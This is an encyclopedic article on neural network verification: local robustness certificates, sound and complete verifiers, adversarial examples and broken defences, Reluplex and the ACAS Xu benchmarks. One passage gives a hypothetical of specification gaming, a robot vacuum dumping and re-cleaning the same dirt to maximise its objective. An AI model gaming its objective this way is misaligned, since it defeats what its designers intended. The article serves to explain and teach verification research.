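# Certified local robustness and the limits of neural network verification

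## Networks, specifications and certificates

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science concerned with proving what a trained neural network will output for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Its aims come from formal methods, mathematical techniques that engineers have used to prove ordinary software correct, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler for the C language. A neural network, like a program, follows a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so in principle the same kind of proof is possible. But a training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers in those steps, adjusting them until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

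Most work in the field concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at a chosen input if it gives every nearby input the same label. Researchers call a proof of this property a certificate, and the set of inputs it covers the certified region. A certificate for a photograph covers only that photograph and slightly altered versions of it.

### What a network computes

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers in which the output of one layer is the input of the next. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. In the networks that verifiers handle, this function is most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score for each possible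 label, and the predicted label is the one with the highest score.

The network behaves like different weighted sums in different parts of the input space, depending on which ReLUs pass their number through and which return zero. Without the ReLUs, the whole chain would reduce to a single weighted sum.

All of this is visible in the weights, and yet the weights seldom reveal what the network does. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, compares two tiny networks of the same shape, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. One of them computes

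ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

The last two terms always add up to x2, so the output is x2 plus whatever x1 has over it, which is the larger of the two numbers. The other network computes

0.24·ReLU(0.33x1 + 0.2x2) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x1 + 1.13x2) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x1 − 1.03x2) + 0.07.

The purpose of this network is much harder to determine. Bollig gives sample outputs of 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These suggest that the network roughly computes the same maximum function, which would be very hard to tell from its ten numbers alone. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) call inspection by hand infeasible for networks of practical size.

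In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether an AI system could do the reading instead. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight of several image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks, each of which had about 125,000 parameters. It did well at local arithmetic. It worked out from one network's stored statistics that training had stopped after about three updates. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. However, it often misinterpreted what it found. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, the model located the vehicle group at its new positions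 but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it was relying on the familiar order of the labels.

These were mostly single runs with one model, and Ahmed does not take them to refute an earlier report by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra read a small network's weights and named the game the network played. The prompt in that report explained what each input stood for, unlike Ahmed's. Even a model that could reliably identify a network's task from its weights would not replace a verifier, because knowing that a network recognises traffic signs does not establish whether some slightly altered stop sign gets the wrong label.

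### Stating a verification problem

A proof needs an exact statement. For ordinary programs, a natural one is often easy to find, for instance that the program always finishes. For an image classifier, the natural statement would be that it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. Bollig explains that this would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore use narrower properties that they can write down. For example, they might require a small network to agree with a larger one on a given set of inputs, so that the small one can safely replace the larger, or require a loan decision to stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes.

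A specification usually has two parts, a condition on the input and a condition on the output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use the programmer's terms for them, precondition and postcondition. If X is the set of inputs that meet the first condition, ψ is the condition on the output, and f is the network, then the verification problem is to decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

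Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that, in practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X that violates ψ. One counterexample is enough to refute the property. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property is true.

Verification covers every point of X, whereas a test checks only one, so any finite number of tests leaves the rest of an infinite set unchecked. Bollig's three sample outputs are tests, and all three fit the idea that the second network roughly computes a maximum. But for the input (−5, −3), all three ReLUs return zero and the network outputs 0.07, although the larger number is −3. The output cannot fall below 0.07 for any input, because a ReLU never returns a negative number and the network multiplies its three ReLUs by positive weights before adding 0.07.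 This short argument is a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

### Local robustness

Let f have one score for each label, and let x₀ be an input with label y₀. The network is locally robust at x₀, with perturbation radius ε, if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the highest score in f(x) is the score of y₀.

An input x that breaks this condition is an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that receives a different label. For robustness, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) requires only that the label stay the same across the whole set, whereas Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also require the label to be correct. A network that gave every input the same label would be perfectly robust under the weaker definition.

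Verifying local robustness can also be stated as a minimisation problem. The lead of y₀ at an input is its score minus the highest score of any other class. If the smallest lead within distance ε of x₀ is positive, the network is robust at x₀. Much of the difficulty lies in finding this minimum, or a lower bound on it, over a very large set of inputs.

The size of the set depends on ε and on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The inputs within ε of x₀ are called a "ball" in either case, although in two dimensions the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disk.

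A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Computers store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. A common choice of radius is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance, which allows each of the 3,072 values to move up or down by as much as eight steps, in any combination. People barely notice such a change. If no value is close to 0 or 255, each can take 17 different values, so the ball contains 17³⁰⁷² storable pictures, roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros, which is too many to test one by one.

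An ℓ2 ball allows a different set of changes. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a single colour value could move by half its range if no other value changed. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each can move by little more than two steps out of 255. A radius is therefore meaningful only when the distance measure is also given.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang also define a maximal safe radius, the largest ε for which all inputs within ε of x₀ get the same label as x₀. It is intractable to compute in general, but a certificate at some radius gives a lower bound, and the distance from x₀ to an adversarial example gives an upper bound.

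### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the single output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The label is A if y is below 2.5, and B otherwise. At (0, 0) the output is 0, so the label is A. The permitted inputs form a square, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). Local robustness at that point with ε = 1 therefore means that no input in the square has label B. The network's two ReLUs are the first layer of a larger worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang.

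Each ReLU either passes its sum through or returns zero, which leaves four cases.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Output y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero or more | zero or more | 2·x1 | 2, because x1 is at most 1 |
| zero or more | negative | x1 + x2 | below 2, because x1 is less than x2 |
| negative | zero or more | x1 − x2 | below 2, because x1 is less than −x2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

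The true maximum of y is therefore 2, which y attains along the square's whole edge x1 = 1. Since 2 is below 2.5, every input in the square has label A. The table is a complete proof of local robustness, and the square is its certified region. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1 is a disc inside the square, so the same proof covers it.

The maximum is 2 because the two ReLUs cannot be large together. The first reaches 2 at (1, 1) and the second at (1, −1), but raising x2 increases one sum and lowers the other by the same amount. Any method that ignores this dependence will overestimate the maximum of y.

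The property fails if the square of allowed inputs is large enough. The same four cases show that the maximum of y on a square of radius r is 2r, so the label stays A at every radius below 1.25. At radius 1.5, the point (1.5, 0) is a counterexample, with y = 3 and label B. Two ReLUs produced four cases here, and each additional ReLU can double the count, so a table like this quickly becomes impractical as networks grow.

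### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs automatically. It can prove the property, find a counterexample, or return an inconclusive result (*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, 2025).

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness gives a certificate its value, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound. A program that tested a million random points and reported "proved" when none of them failed would be unsound, because it might have missed a point that fails. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Boetius and colleagues also require a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine.

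Some authors define soundness and completeness differently. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a sound verifier as one that misses no violations but may raise false alarms, and a complete verifier as one that raises no false alarms. The two accounts are compatible if we consider what an incomplete verifier does when it fails to find a proof. If it rejects the network, it will sometimes reject a robust one, which is a false alarm. If it reports "inconclusive", it makes no mistake but leaves the user without an answer.

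Incomplete verifiers are useful because they are fast. They compute a range that is certain to contain the network's true outputs but may be wider than necessary, and they succeed when the whole range satisfies the specification. Complete verifiers can take exponential time, so users set a time limit. A complete verifier that reaches this limit leaves the question undecided, as an incomplete verifier does when its range doesn't satisfy the specification.

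### Clean and certified accuracy

A certificate covers only one input, so to describe a whole network, researchers run a verifier on each picture in a test set and report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which the verifier also proves local robustness at a stated radius, so it can never exceed clean accuracy.

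Certified accuracy is often much lower than clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues report that one CIFAR-10 network labelled 5,418 of 10,000 test pictures correctly (54.18% clean accuracy), and that 3,527 of those were proved robust at ε = 8/255 (35.27% certified accuracy). For the other 1,891, either some permitted change alters the label or the verifier reached its 1,000-second time limit without a result. Both figures are low partly because the network's training favoured certifiability over ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, a much easier task of classifying handwritten digits, a network trained by the same method reached 98.66% clean and 93.73% certified accuracy at the far larger radius of 0.3.

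Another of their CIFAR-10 networks, tested at the smaller radius of 2/255, labelled 80.04% of the test pictures correctly. An attack program, which searches for adversarial examples but can miss them, found none for 68.76% of the pictures. A fast incomplete verifier certified 50.09%. For almost 19% of the test set, therefore, an adversarial example had been neither found nor ruled out. A slower, complete verifier can settle some of these cases. In published results for the same training method, with a clean accuracy of 80.11%, certified accuracy was 51.35% with incomplete verification and 63.24% with complete verification. Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier as well as the network. If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of test pictures at which the network is robust.

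It also covers only those test pictures. Designers would like to know whether a network is robust around every input, a property called global robustness, but according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), global verifiers cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can. Designers usually certify a sample of inputs instead and treat the result as an estimate. This is good enough for comparing two networks, but a new picture has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it.

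## How small input changes became the standard property to verify

Researchers once hoped to prove much more about AI than a certificate for one picture can show. Older proposals concerned everything an AI might do, including changing its own code. Researchers narrowed their aim as trained networks became the usual way to build AI, because nobody could write down the correct behaviour for most of the networks' tasks.

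### Proofs about an AI's own code

One ambitious early proposal is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, presented as a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary routine for acting in the world and a second routine that searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function to maximise. A typical utility function is

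u = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) ],

the expected sum of the rewards r from the present step t to the end of the machine's life at step T.

The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now yields higher utility than keeping the present code. When it finds both, the machine switches. Keeping the present code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a switch that passes this test is also better than waiting.

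Schmidhuber acknowledged limits that follow from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. With limited time, it must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. The axioms are another weak point. The machine receives its rewards as input, and in one of Schmidhuber's examples the total rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A proof from that axiom concerns only the reward signal, and whether the signal tracks anything people want depends on whoever wrote the axioms.

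Chip design gave some reason for optimism. A manufacturer cannot easily patch a chip after selling it, so engineers guide a theorem prover through the main steps of a correctness proof, and a simple checker verifies every step. Such a checker makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI that could both invent designs and prove things about them might therefore rewrite itself many times without changing its goals.

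Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, also hoped that engineers could verify the designs of AI systems as well as the ordinary software beneath them. Their agenda was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The agenda describes agents built from separate modules, such as a predictive model, a utility function and a learning element, so that engineers could prove something about each module and combine the results. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark conceded that the field lacked a formal theory for comparing such designs.

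Self-modifying systems posed a harder problem. Suppose an AI accepts a successor only after proving that the successor's proofs are reliable. If both reason from the same axioms, the AI must prove that its own axioms are reliable. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove even its own consistency. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this obstacle.

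The designers of a neural network choose its layers, and training determines its weights. The trained network therefore has no separate module that states its goal and could be the subject of a theorem.

### What a proof about ordinary software starts from

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a full proof of a conventional program, a kernel of roughly 8,700 lines of C. The proof shows that the code behaves as a formal specification describes, and the paper puts the effort at about 20 person-years. The specification could be written because a kernel's designers decide what each of its operations should do.

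Proofs of this kind have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes.

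EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. This property came from the fuzz tests. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A crash is a fault in almost any program, so nobody had to define what each library should do. As a result, a library that decoded every image wrongly without crashing would satisfy the property.

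Specifying what a program should do is still slow. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's code. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but deny that such a run proves the code correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

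Proving that a neural network won't crash is almost useless, because a feed-forward network returns a score for every label whatever the input. Its failures are wrong answers, and a proof that rules them out needs some statement of which answers are right.

### The first proofs about a trained network

In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella published *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, which they believed to be the first study of formal verification for this kind of machine learning. Their network took the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It had three hidden neurons and 25 adjustable numbers. Instead of the ReLU, each hidden neuron used the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

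All 141 training examples came from the region between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, which the two researchers considered safe for the arm. They therefore required that the network never predict a position outside that range for any permitted joint angles.

They could not reason exactly about the logistic curve, so they covered it with boxes. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so over a step of width p it rises by at most p/4 and fits inside a box of that height. A solver then searched the boxes for a violation. If it found none, the real network had none either. Otherwise, the program ran the real network on the input the solver had found. If the network's output stayed within the range, the alarm was false, and the program tried again with narrower boxes.

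The network's estimated error was 0.024 metres, which Pulina and Tacchella thought most users would find very satisfactory. But the verifier found joint angles for which the prediction fell outside ±0.55 metres, and the tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres, 64% wider than the one they wanted. After they added the false alarms to the training data and retrained the network, the verifier could prove a tighter range of ±0.45 metres.

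Even at this size, greater precision took much more computing time. In one easy case, making the boxes a hundred times narrower raised the solver's running time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

This property covers every permitted input, whereas local robustness covers only inputs close to a given one. It was also easy to state, because the safe range came from the task. Pulina and Tacchella mention similar limits elsewhere, such as the maximum dose of a drug. An image classifier has no comparable limit on its output, since each label is correct for some picture. Later researchers proved other task-specific properties, for instance of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks used to test the solver Reluplex in 2017. However, each new task needs someone who knows it well enough to write the requirements.

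### Adversarial examples and broken defences

The discovery that small changes to an image can make a classifier fail gave researchers a property worth proving. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for small changes that would produce a different label. They found changes too slight for people to notice. One network labelled an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Many of the altered pictures also caused errors in other networks, including some with different layers or different training data.

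Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave in a largely linear way, so that tiny changes to many inputs add up. Consider one weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, with weights that average 0.1 in size. Move each value by 8/255, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The sum changes by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6, although no single value has moved by more than about 0.03. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a whole network:

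x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is, and ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss changes with each input value. Where that rate isn't zero, the value moves by exactly ε, so the attack stays within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* links the popularity of ℓ∞ distance in verification to this attack.

Researchers proposed many defences, and stronger attacks soon broke most of them. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced attacks that succeeded against it every time. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

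Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained many of these false successes. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the network robust. For example, rounding each input value to a coarse grid makes the gradient zero almost everywhere but does not remove the adversarial examples. An attacker can still compute a useful gradient by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation. The researchers examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

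They had left out defences that came with certificates. A sound certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including those nobody has invented, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attack doesn't work. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) makes this case for verification, citing Carlini and Wagner's results against earlier defences, and names scale as the main difficulty. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had already built a verifier for image classifiers in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be satisfied. They said they were motivated by adversarial changes to images.

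### The specification problem

Robustness to small changes is only part of what people want from a classifier. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked how one could specify the part of a self-driving car that tells people apart from other objects. As with dogs and cats, nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. Engineers instead define the task with labelled examples, which don't specify the correct answer for any other picture.

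One remedy they proposed is to specify the whole system. A requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from obstacles is easy to write as a formula, and engineers can then work out what the perception component must do to meet it. But proving the requirement takes a mathematical model of the car, its sensors and the road, and the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

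Russell and colleagues describe a verification theorem about an AI system as a statement that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The theorem can be true and the system still harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is that a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its dirt container, it will dump and clean up the same dirt indefinitely. They add that nobody can straightforwardly verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

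The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, points out that valid requirements for a general AI are hard to write in advance because people will want to use it in more and more environments.

### Why the ε-ball became the standard

Local robustness avoids most of this difficulty. A person has already labelled one photograph as a cat, and the specification requires the same label for every picture within ε of it. This requires no definition of "cat" or of harm. The only assumption is that a change of at most ε never turns a cat into something else, which is plausible if ε is small.

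The property also suits the available tools. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ∞ ball is defined by two linear inequalities, a lower and an upper bound, for each of the 3,072 input values. The output condition compares the correct label's score with each of the other nine. Solvers and optimisation programs accept constraints of this form directly.

Specifications also don't have to be written one by one. Once someone has chosen a distance measure and a radius, a short program can turn the 10,000 labelled pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, or any other labelled collection, into verification problems, one per picture. Researchers can rank both networks and verifiers by certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The network's accuracy under attack, on the same pictures at the same radius, gives an upper limit on certified accuracy.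 The ε-ball resembles the no-crash property of software libraries, since both are modest enough to apply almost anywhere without an expert in the particular case.

By 2022 robustness was the most discussed property of neural networks, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which reviews 39 works on proving it. It also describes a trade-off in choosing the radius, which is the largest input change the proof covers. A proof for too small a radius shows little about how robust the network really is, but too large a radius includes pictures that ought to get a different label.

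Distance doesn't always match what people notice, either. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera picture in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. They concede the example is arguably artificial. The change affects a tiny part of the picture, but turning a dark pixel bright green changes its value by far more than eight steps out of 255, so a certificate for the usual ℓ∞ ball would not cover it.

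### What AI safety researchers hoped verification would add

People concerned with the safety of more powerful systems thought this work could lead to something broader. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the case in *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* (2018). Training improves a system's average performance, but a powerful system might do irreversible damage by failing once, on a rare or unfamiliar input. He discussed three ways to prevent such failures: adversarial training, which trains the system on inputs where an attacker has made it fail; interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs; and verification.

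Verification is attractive because it does not depend on anyone finding the bad input first. But for Christiano's purpose, the verified property would have to rule out catastrophic actions on every input the system might meet. Verifying an ε-ball guarantees only that the label stays the same near an input someone has already chosen.

DeepMind's programme began closer to existing methods. In *Towards Robust and Verified AI*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) described three lines of work: searching efficiently for violations of a specification, training networks to satisfy it, and proving that they do. They treated robustness to small input changes as one specification among many. Another might require a network that predicts the motion of a physical system to obey the laws of physics. Because correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, they suggested that future systems learn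 further specifications from people's judgements of their behaviour. Nobody would then have to write those specifications by hand, but a proof would show only that the network satisfies the learned specification, which might be wrong.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also revived the older and larger hope in *Provably safe systems*, where they argue that the only path to guaranteed safe and controlled general AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. They expected this to become feasible soon, with advanced AI doing the formal verification and with help from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries support the forecast that AI would do the verification, which used to require years of expert effort. But those proofs concern conventional code, and the fuzz tests already supplied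 the property to prove, whereas someone would still have to state the requirements for a general AI.

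## Exact verification with SMT solvers and integer programming

The table in the first section shows a proof of a property of a two-ReLU network by checking four cases. Complete verifiers apply the same idea to networks with hundreds or thousands of ReLUs, where they must avoid checking most of the cases one by one.

### From a network to a set of constraints

A complete verifier usually encodes the network, the permitted inputs and a violation of the property as a single set of constraints, so any solution is a counterexample.

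The small network from the first section has the output y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and the label is A as long as y stays below 2.5. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU and h the number that leaves it. A counterexample in the square around (0, 0) must then satisfy

Consider a small network whose inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. Its two hidden units compute z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 before activation, and h1 and h2 after activation. The network's output is y = h1 + h2. The solver checks whether any allowed input gives y ≥ 2.5.

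All of these constraints are linear. Each ReLU adds a choice:

either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern records which ReLUs are active. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that checking any one pattern is easy, because the network then computes only weighted sums, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good solvers discard many patterns at once, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist.

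A ReLU is stable if its input z cannot change sign anywhere in the permitted set, and unstable otherwise. In the same small network around the point (0.8, 0) with ε = 0.1, both sums lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so both ReLUs are stable and always active. Therefore y equals 2·x1 throughout the set, and a single calculation gives its maximum, 1.8. Only unstable ReLUs require checking both the active and inactive cases, so the exponent in 2ⁿ needs to count only those.

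### How Reluplex postpones the choices

Before 2017, specialised verifiers such as Pulina and Tacchella's handled networks with at most about 20 hidden neurons. General SMT solvers accepted larger networks, but they tended to try combinations of active and inactive ReLUs one at a time. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, delays choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible.

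It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a trial value. These values satisfy all the equations from the start, but some may lie outside their allowed limits. The algorithm brings one such variable back within its limits by adjusting another that has room to move, then repeats the process. It stops when every variable is within its limits, which gives a solution, or when a variable is outside its limits and no adjustment to another variable can bring it back, which proves that there is no solution.

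Reluplex treats z and h as separate variables and allows their values to temporarily violate h = ReLU(z). Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0.

1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = h1 + h2 true, it also raises h1 to 0.5.
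2. All variables are now within their limits, but z1 = 0 and h1 = 0.5 do not fit h1 = ReLU(z1). Reluplex repairs the pair by raising z1 to 0.5.
3. Since z1 must equal x, it raises x to 0.5.
4. Since z2 must equal −x, it lowers z2 to −0.5. The value of h2 is still 0, which is correct for a negative z2.

Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 answers the query without a single choice between active and inactive.

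In larger networks, repairing one ReLU can break another, and the process might never end. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and, at the fifth, splits the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0, then searches each separately. Katz and colleagues chose five because it worked well in experiments.

Reluplex also uses the equations to compute tighter limits on each variable as it runs. If the lower limit of some z rises above zero, that ReLU must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. If a variable's lower limit ends up above its upper limit, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits was responsible, it undoes the last three at once instead of exploring their alternatives.

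Katz and colleagues proved the procedure sound and complete. But their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and although it checked for accumulated rounding error, they did not claim it was strictly sound.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. The developers replaced the table with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

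Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, and strong right turn. Unlike most classifiers, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

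Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties that each cover a range of situations. Property 3, for example, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and both aircraft are fast. Property 8 is that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network advises either the same turn again or "clear of conflict".

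| Property | Situation and requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear" | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
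| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 proved | 50.1 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear" | 1 violated | 11.1 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 proved | 27.7 hours |
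| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

The queries that Reluplex settled took about ten days of computing in total. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, since the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix this. The 35 violations of property 2 came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. All ten properties concern a single advisory, so none establishes that an aircraft following a series of advisories will avoid a collision.

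Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five inputs to one of the networks. At one of them, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. A larger radius lets more ReLUs change phase, which leaves more cases to examine.

The same networks are still a benchmark in VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verifiers held yearly since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the benchmark now has 186 problems, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. Each problem has a limit of 116 seconds, so the full set takes at most six hours. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours on each network for which it proved property 1. A tool that slow would exceed the limit and score nothing on those problems today, though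 current entrants also run on faster hardware.

### One ReLU as an integer program

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved none and the others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast whenever it did not have to split into cases.

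Gurobi solves mixed-integer programs, which combine linear constraints with some variables that must be whole numbers. One such variable, a, can represent the choice at a ReLU, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Suppose z lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove that h = ReLU(z) is then equivalent to

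h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a = 0 or 1.

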